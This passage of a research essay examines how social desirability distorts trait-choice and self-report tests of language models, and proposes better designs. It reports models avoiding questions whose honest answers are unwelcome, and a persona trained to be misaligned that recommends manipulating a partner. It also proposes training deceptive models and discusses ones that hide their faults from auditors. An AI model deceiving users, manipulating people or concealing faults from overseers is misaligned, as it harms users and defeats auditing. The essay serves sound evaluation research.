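The paper also gives 40% as Claude's figure without an assigned trait. For GPT-4o, neutral wording lowered agreement by 21 percentage points and loaded wording by 36, so over half of the effect remained with neutral wording. But percentages can't fall far once they are near zero. In log-odds, the drops are about 1.1 and 4.1, so little more than a quarter of the effect remained. The 4.1 is rough because it is based on a single agreement in 100 runs.

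In a third task, teams of five developed research ideas, and the effect of wording depended on the model. GPT-4o's teams reached an average of 10.5 milestones without an assigned trait, 8.9 with neutral wording and 3.5 with loaded wording. Grok-3's teams reached 17.0, 12.4 and 11.8, and DeepSeek's results showed the same pattern. For those two models, the unpleasantness of the words explains very little of the drop, because the neutral wording was much more pleasant and lowered the average almost as much.

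Keluskar and colleagues can't fully separate approval from content, because their paraphrase changed both. The paraphrase isn't really neutral, since Anderson's raters considered "direct" favourable, and "candid" and "independent-minded" are usually compliments. It also drops selfishness, the instruction to be uncooperative and every "very". Selfishness, unlike candour, gives a seller a reason to turn down a fair price. The results from the software teams also suggest that the content changed. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o and Grok-3 produced almost no disagreements, which is odd for agents that are supposed to be sceptical of consensus.

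A better paraphrase would keep the selfishness and remove only the condemnation. For example, the prompt could tell the model to accept a deal only if it serves the model's own side, and to give no weight to what the other side gains. People would then rate the desirability of both prompts to show how much the rewording had changed approval. High agreeableness needs the same treatment. Keluskar and colleagues used favourable adjectives to make GPT-4o highly agreeable, and it reached agreement in 71% of runs, but they didn't try a neutral version of that prompt.

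### Actions in place of self-descriptions

Another approach is to put the model in a situation and ask what it would do. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, called TRAIT. The researchers started with 71 statements from two human questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on the Dark Triad. With GPT-4's help, they expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions and then into 8,000 situations. Each situation comes with four possible actions, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it.

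For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a situation in which someone walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. When the person asks what to do, the model can recommend walking alone or taking up a quiet hobby, or it can recommend keeping the social walks or inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class. None of the options contains the word "outgoing", and none is obviously the better answer.

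The new format made models much more willing to answer. When they could reply freely, they refused about half of the questions on the human questionnaires but only about 3% of those in TRAIT. Their choices also depended on the situation. Lee and colleagues wrote five situations for each description, and for just over half of the agreeableness descriptions, the models' answers split two to three. Asking about a trait name can't reveal this variation because the name applies to every situation at once.

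Lee and colleagues asked two psychologists to judge whether each option indicated a high or low level of its trait. On a sample of 200 items, the psychologists were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, a reader can often identify the level just from how desirable an option sounds. If one action is sensible and another is careless, the sensible one is probably high in conscientiousness. Identifying the trait itself is much harder. In a related test, GPT-4 judged the level correctly for all 120 statements from another questionnaire, but picked the right trait out of five for only 55% of them.

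Models still gave socially desirable answers after the trait names were removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained as assistants averaged 78 for agreeableness, 91 for conscientiousness and 9 for the Dark Triad, compared with 67, 82 and 27 for base models. The assistant models might have better dispositions, or they might recognise desirable behaviour as easily as desirable trait names. General desirability can't fully explain these scores, because the assistant models also scored lower on openness and extraversion, which are both desirable traits. Lee and colleagues point out that the profile resembles what people want in a teaching assistant, so role desirability may be a better explanation.

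In one family of models, training on example replies raised the agreeableness of these answers by 22.9 points, and the preference training that followed raised it by only 0.6. By contrast, preference training had the larger effect in Berg and Kaiser's experiment with meaningless zones. Choosing approved actions and choosing whatever seems positive may therefore have partly different origins, although the two experiments used different models and training data.

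Later tests have kept the format, including the one Popa and colleagues used for the Dark Triad. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the researchers gave each four-option scenario to each model 30 times, shuffling the options every time. Shuffling does not control for how socially desirable each option is. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) uses a prompt to score situational items on realism and on how strongly the situation brings out the trait, but not on how desirable the actions are. The highest realism score requires details such as stakes and emotions, which could make the admirable choice more obvious.

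A description without evaluative words can still name an action that almost everyone approves of, such as returning a lost wallet. People also approve of doing things well. "Catches every mistake" describes a success that anyone would want to claim, while "checks each figure twice" describes a habit. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues found that both experts and laypeople could identify questionnaire statements about how competently a person performs a behaviour, and that answers to these statements created a general factor. Motives have a similar effect, since staying silent to spare someone's feelings sounds better than staying silent to avoid trouble.

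### Writing and checking the descriptions

Descriptions for a trait-choice test should therefore leave out success and motive as well as praise. These are invented examples:

| Trait name | Description that still carries approval | More neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| methodical | Organises its work well and rarely makes mistakes | Completes the steps of a task in a fixed order and lists them |
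| concise | Gets to the point without wasting the user's time | Answers in three sentences or fewer when it can |
| playful | Brightens the conversation with humour | Adds jokes or wordplay to answers on everyday topics |

The students' failed attempts at rewording are a good reason to collect ratings before using any of these descriptions. One group should rate how desirable each trait name is in an AI assistant, and another should rate the descriptions. The descriptions don't need to be exactly neutral, as long as the two in each pair are about equally desirable. The limit suggested earlier for pairs of words, 0.25 points on a scale from −3 to +3, would work here too.

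Other readers, who haven't seen the original names, should then match each description to a name from a list of perhaps ten. If they can't, the description no longer identifies the trait. The list should include names with similar meanings, because "methodical" is harder to tell from "structured" than from "playful".

The list of words that readers choose from should include favourable and unfavourable names for the same behaviour. If a description of plain speaking is neutral, some readers should call it "direct" and others "blunt", while very few should call it "diplomatic". If nearly everyone picks "direct", the description is probably still favourable. This check works only if the two words are about equally familiar, since readers may otherwise pick the more common one.

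The model should also name the trait that each description refers to, in a separate conversation and without a list of names to choose from. If it reads "completes the steps of a task in a fixed order" and answers "methodical", the favourable name could still influence its choice even though the name never appears in the prompt. This problem has no complete solution, because a description clear enough for readers will usually be clear enough for the model. But the researcher can record the names the model supplies and check whether, among descriptions that people rate as equally desirable, it prefers those to which it gives flattering names.

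A trait's name and its neutral description should lead to similar behaviour, which the researcher can check by assigning the model one or the other and comparing the replies. If "concise" produces 150-word answers and its description produces 40-word answers, a difference in the model's choices could come from answer length rather than the desirability of the name. The judge in the main test should also use the descriptions, or something countable like length, so that the loaded names don't affect the scoring.

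### A proposed test that crosses names with descriptions

Replacing names with descriptions shows whether the ranking changes, but not exactly why. A more informative design would show the model a name and a description together and vary them separately. None of the experiments described above did this.

The names have to fit the descriptions. If the prompt defined "direct" as hinting at disagreements, the model might ignore the definition or treat the question as a trick. But the same description of plain speaking can appear under either "direct" or "blunt", and the same description of leading up gently to a disagreement can appear under either "diplomatic" or "indirect".

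In another condition, the names would be invented words, such as "velt" and "noric", that the prompt defines only by behaviour. Each invented word should go with each description half of the time, in case the model likes the sound of one of them. The model's choice would then depend on the behaviour, apart from any real name it supplies for itself. Suppose it chooses as follows:

| Name given to plain speaking | Name given to the gentler manner | Plain speaking chosen | Log-odds |
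|---|---|---|---|
| velt or noric | noric or velt | 60% | 0.4 |
| direct | indirect | 80% | 1.4 |
| blunt | diplomatic | 35% | −0.6 |

If the model's choices depended only on the behaviour, all three rates would be 60%. If they depended only on the names, the rate with invented names would be about 50%. Here the last two log-odds average 0.4, the same as with invented names, and half the difference between them is 1.0. The model therefore has a mild preference for plain speaking, which favourable names can strengthen and unfavourable names can reverse.

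Real results will probably be less tidy. The average for the real names could differ from the result for invented ones because the four words aren't balanced in desirability, or because they add meaning to the descriptions. Showing a definition beside each name should make any added meaning less of a problem than showing the name alone, but may not remove it. One description might also be easier to carry out than the other, but this wouldn't distort the estimated effect of the names because the same two descriptions appear in every condition.

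With 400 trials in each of the three conditions, half in each order, the estimate of 1.0 would have a margin of error of about 0.16. Each pair of behaviours would take 1,200 trials, so the 25,000 trials that Maiya and colleagues used for each ranking would cover about 20 pairs. A researcher could start with traits that describe how someone works, such as "methodical" and "concise". A word like "wise" would be a poor candidate because it is mostly praise, and a list of wise actions would be a list of actions people approve of.

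If a model's choices depend on the descriptions and not on the trait names attached to them, the favourable sound of the names can't be the cause. The model might still prefer a behaviour because people approve of it. Some traits, such as honesty, can't be described neutrally, and for these the test doesn't show whether that preference is a distortion or part of the model's character.

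## Whether a preference for desirable traits is a bias or a disposition

Every correction for desirability faces the objection that a preference for desirable traits may reflect the model's actual dispositions. Developers train assistants to be honest, patient and considerate, and people like those traits. If the training works, the model should choose "honest" over "manipulative" almost every time, and its other choices should also follow desirability closely, because its dispositions do. A large weight on desirability (g in the formula for trait choices) would then be part of the model's character, and removing its effect would be a mistake.

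Matching also removes the comparison between honesty and deception, which matters most to an auditor, someone who checks a model for dangerous behaviour.

A model can choose the more desirable trait word just by identifying which word people prefer, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of adjectives much as people do. A model that lies whenever lying benefits it can identify that word as well as an honest model can. The choice is useful to a developer only if it predicts what the model does when no prompt tells it to adopt a trait.

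### The dispute over human questionnaires

Psychologists argued about this for decades, mostly over the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire used to assess mental disorders. People who look healthy on one of its scales tend to look healthy on many others. In *Response Sets in Standard and Experimental Personality Scales*, Edwards and Walsh discuss an analysis of 58 MMPI scales and three others, in which one large factor accounted for much of this overlap. Edwards interpreted that factor as a tendency to give desirable answers.

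Edwards also built a scale to measure this tendency. Ten judges sorted MMPI statements into desirable and undesirable ones, and Edwards kept those on which all ten agreed. But some of the statements came from an anxiety scale, so a calm person who truthfully denies being anxious gets a high desirability score, and so does an anxious person who hides it.

Jackson and Messick (1960), in *Acquiescence and Desirability as Response Determinants on the MMPI*, tried to separate desirability from content by building five new scales whose statements varied randomly in content but systematically in desirability. Mixing the content doesn't fully separate the two, because most undesirable statements in a questionnaire about mental illness describe symptoms, and someone with many symptoms will accurately agree with many of them.

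Block (1965), in *The challenge of response sets*, argued that the large factor reflects real differences between people. Block still found the factor using statements that were close to neutral in desirability.

Questionnaires alone could not settle the dispute, because an accurate favourable answer looks the same as an exaggerated one. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, therefore compared the self-descriptions of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses. If a desirability scale measures only exaggeration, using it to correct the self-descriptions should bring them closer to the spouses' ratings. The correction did not improve agreement, and for many traits it reduced it, apparently because it removed some real information about people's personalities. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) list several other studies in which such corrections failed to help.

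People also exaggerate, at least when they have something to gain. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* compares the desirability scores of two groups of army officer trainees (57 and 62 people) when they applied and three years later. The trainees generally scored higher as applicants, which suggests that they were trying to impress. But those who scored high the first time also tended to score high the second time. This suggests a lasting difference between people, although that difference could be a habit of self-flattery.

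This history is a good reason not to assume that everything related to desirability is bias, but it is a weaker argument against matched pairs. McCrae and Costa adjusted each person's answers using a separate desirability score, whereas matching changes the options people choose between. The meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues also gives no sign that forced-choice tests predict outcomes worse than ratings do. Spouses have watched each other for years, though even they may share a flattering opinion. Nobody has a comparable record of a new language model, so researchers have to measure its behaviour themselves.

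### What models' self-descriptions predict

Results from questionnaires are discouraging. Han and colleagues found that the significant links between models' self-reported traits and their behaviour ran in the expected direction about as often as they would by chance. Large models did slightly better, at 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above the 50% expected by chance.

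These questionnaires measured broad traits that psychologists had defined for people. Even in humans, such traits predict specific behaviour poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A questionnaire about things language models do might predict their behaviour better.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared models' self-reports with human ratings of their behaviour. The questionnaire had 300 statements about behaviour such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered it 30 times, and 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

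Language models acting as judges agreed with the self-reports more than human judges did. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings and at 0.18 with the humans' ratings. Models may share an idea of what a responsive assistant sounds like that differs from people's. This could also affect trait-choice tests, since a model judges every reply in them.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, came closer to controlling for desirability. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as general advice. From these they produced 2,262 dilemmas, each with one action that fits the advice and one that goes against it. Ten people judged which action was preferable in each dilemma. The researchers then asked 25 models to recommend one action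 in their own words, 20 times per dilemma, and to rate their agreement with the general advice from 1 to 7.

To compare models' self-ratings with their recommendations, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas in which fewer than 70% of people preferred the same action. This works much like a matched pair, because a model can't succeed by recommending whatever people admire. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

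That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the middle of a rating scale doesn't correspond to 50% of dilemmas. The researchers had also selected dilemmas that divide people, so an average person would pick the impulsive action about half of the time too. The self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive or more empathetic advice than others, which is stronger evidence. Including the dilemmas with a clear favourite weakened the relationship further.

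The result only partly carries over to trait choices. A model could choose "cautious" over "impulsive" and still advise people to act on impulse. For example, Grok 4 told a user to book a trip to Iceland in a five-minute sale before checking savings or work dates, although every human rater preferred to wait. But in a trait-choice trial, the prompt would tell the model to be cautious, which might change its advice. Trait choices also avoid the directional bias that Meyer and colleagues found in ratings, so they could predict behaviour better, but these studies didn't test that.

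### Choosing and acting in the same conversation

Unlike a questionnaire, a trait-choice test makes the model act out the trait it picks, but in the same conversation as the choice. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters.

They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific behaviours, such as flipping cards carefully in a card game with risky decisions, and then observed those behaviours. In one version, the questions and the task were in the same conversation. In the other, the task began in a new conversation. The researchers repeated this under 54 conditions per model, with different prompts and sampling settings, and correlated the answers with the behaviour:

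| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the connection disappeared when the model's earlier answers were no longer in the conversation. The answers correlated fairly well between the two versions (0.59), but the behaviour did not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the questions in the conversation changed how the models behaved. A trait-choice prompt should have an even stronger effect, since it explicitly tells the model to adopt a trait.

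Results on social bias show even more clearly that favourable answers can be misleading. In conditions where a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers, so predictions based on the stated intention would have been in the wrong direction.

Honesty is the strongest evidence that favourable answers reflect a disposition, because most of the connection remained. But the task measured how reliably models report their confidence, and a model that does this well can still lie about other things. The correlations also compare one model under different conditions, so they don't show that models with more favourable attitudes to honesty are more honest.

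Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour across separate conversations. For the largest Qwen model, which had the best result in the earlier study, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but didn't restore the correlation in any model that had lost it.

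In trait-choice tests, researchers should record the choice in one conversation and measure the behaviour in another, with no trait names in the second prompt. If a model's preference for "honest" then predicts how it behaves, an instruction to act honestly can't be the reason.

### Named values and choices in dilemmas

*Mind the Gap* is closer to the trait-choice format because it ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, from choices between the values' names and from choices in dilemmas. When the models had to pick one option every time, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely. It improved markedly when the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the comparisons of named values, and the researchers left those neutral answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The models gave neutral answers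 in 48% to 100% of the comparisons, so forcing a choice had made many weak or absent preferences look real.

The correlation of 0.7 is encouraging for people who want to use matched pairs. All 16 values sound good, so choices between them depend less on desirability than a choice between honesty and manipulation would. The model's preferences among these values still correlated with its choices in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, however, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.9. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the model only had to name an action.

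When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few clear choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. Putting a model's own ranking of values into its prompt didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it made the Claude models' two rankings agree less.

The trait-choice test has no neutral option, but one would be easy to add. The prompt could let a model with no preference between the two traits respond in its normal manner and report the lack of preference on a hidden line. With random pairs, though, the remaining clear choices might be mostly between good and bad words, which could increase the influence of desirability. A neutral option would work best with pairs matched for desirability.

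### Choices with consequences

A choice is better evidence of a disposition if it has consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they had picked. In one experiment, the tasks were Quora-style questions, which the models themselves labelled for features such as tone and risk of harm.

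Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 Elo points, so such a question would win only about 14% of its matches against an otherwise similar question without that problem. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because the models avoid having to say something unpleasant but don't flatter the user.

A model could choose "honest" in every trait-choice trial and still tend to avoid certain questions. Adopting honesty is easy when the user wants a recipe. But avoiding a question isn't lying, and it doesn't show whether the model would tell the truth if it had to answer. The models also agreed only moderately on how to label the questions, so other features of the questions may explain part of the effect.

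Researchers could add the same downside to a trait-choice test by changing the user messages. Suppose a user asks whether a novel is ready to send to publishers, and the attached chapter clearly isn't. The model must adopt either "straightforward" or "encouraging", both of which are on the list of 144 traits. If it acts straightforward in 70% of trials about recipes but only 30% of trials like this one, the overall ranking would overstate how frank the model is when frankness matters. A person can check whether the reply mentions the chapter's problems.

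Wang and colleagues' results also give some support to the disposition view. The models' preferences among types of question agreed closely, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Krishna and colleagues found similar agreement on traits (0.763 on average), possibly because some trait names are more flattering than others. But Wang and colleagues' questions had no trait names attached, so models from different companies can evidently agree this much for other reasons. However, there were only ten types of question, and some may have seemed more respectable than others.

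Consistent choices don't establish that a preference affects behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated seven models' preferences from their choices between outcomes. The estimates predicted 94% of the models' other choices of the same kind, but using the preferred outcomes as incentives had no reliable effect on how well the models performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences estimated from direct questions to predict choices in the final round of economic games, when models no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would obtain for itself.

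### Models with known faults

Researchers can check a test more directly by using a model that they have trained to have a particular fault. The "misaligned" persona that Maiya and colleagues trained is the best available example. Its trait choices did change, and a benchmark provides some separate evidence about its conduct. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

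| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

All three misaligned models gave fewer true answers, as expected from their constitution. Loss of knowledge could explain some of Llama's drop, since its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also fell by 13.5 points. Qwen's MMLU score hardly changed, so its lower truthfulness more likely came from the persona.

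However, the other two Qwen versions also became about 7 points less truthful, and one of them had a constitution about telling people hard truths. An admirable persona evidently doesn't guarantee more truthful answers. TruthfulQA is an imperfect measure of honesty, because a model can get an answer wrong without any tendency to deceive.

The test also had no word for the misaligned persona's main fault, deceitfulness. The closest opposites among its 144 words, such as "ethical" and "straightforward", cover only part of honesty.

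Adding "honest" and "deceptive" would fix the list, but a model that conceals its fault might still choose "honest". The misaligned models aren't a good test of this because they were often quite open. When a user asked how to assert control in a relationship, the fully trained Llama model recommended "strategic manipulation techniques", such as making the partner feel guilty. Maiya and colleagues noticed that after only the first stage of training, the model manipulated more subtly but more often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant.

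The misaligned models' choices could also have changed because of their training on self-descriptions, and not because of their conduct. To separate the two, researchers could train four models that differ in both respects:

| What the model does | How it describes itself | "Honest" chosen if conduct decides | "Honest" chosen if self-description decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | Honest | Often | Often |
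| Deceives users | Honest | Rarely | Often |
| Tells the truth | Deceptive | Often | Rarely |
| Deceives users | Deceptive | Rarely | Rarely |

The misaligned persona resembles the last row, where both explanations predict the same result. The two middle rows can distinguish between them. The training examples for conduct should contain no trait names. For instance, a model acting as a shop assistant could learn to hide the option of a free repair from a customer about to buy a replacement. Researchers would know the truth in each case, so they could check the model's statements against it without relying on a judge's impression of the model's character.

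The model in the second row should worry an auditor most, and matching traits on desirability may not expose it. A model that has learned to present itself as honest could also choose "honest" over "wise". If it passes both the ordinary and the matched test, correcting for desirability has not detected the concealment.

### Comparing corrected and uncorrected choices

The two views could be tested on a larger group of models, because they differ on which of two scores should better predict a model's honest behaviour in separate conversations. The uncorrected score is how often the model chooses "honest" against all other traits. The corrected score subtracts an estimate of how strongly that model's choices follow desirability in general.

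Suppose models differ in two unrelated ways, a specific preference for honesty and a general preference for desirable traits, and both differences are equally large. The uncorrected score is the sum of the two, while the corrected score contains only the specific preference. The last two columns show how well each score would correlate with honest behaviour, if chance also affects behaviour as much as either preference does:

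| What honest behaviour depends on, apart from chance | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the specific preference | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Both preferences | 0.82 | 0.58 |

If the corrected score predicts behaviour better, the general preference for desirable traits is mostly a bias, at least for predicting honesty. If the uncorrected score predicts behaviour better, the general preference is part of what makes a model behave honestly, and the correction removes useful information. McCrae and Costa applied the same logic to people. A regression that includes the general and specific preferences separately would be more informative, because it would show how much each adds. If neither score predicts behaviour, correcting for desirability would make little practical difference.

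The behavioural tests have to include situations where honesty has a downside and there is little sign that anyone will check. Otherwise, a model that only appears honest will do well on both the trait choices and the behavioural tests, and the uncorrected score will predict behaviour for the wrong reason. The group should also include models trained to have faults, because if every model chooses "honest" 98% or 99% of the time and rarely lies, there will be little difference in behaviour for either score to predict.

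If the two scores correlate with behaviour at 0.5 and 0.3, and with each other at 0.8, researchers would need about 70 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two correlations. Maiya and colleagues released 33 trained models, but these come from only three original models and so provide less independent evidence than 33 unrelated ones. Researchers could cheaply train more small models with different combinations of conduct and self-description, but they would then have to check whether the result also holds for the much larger models that people use.
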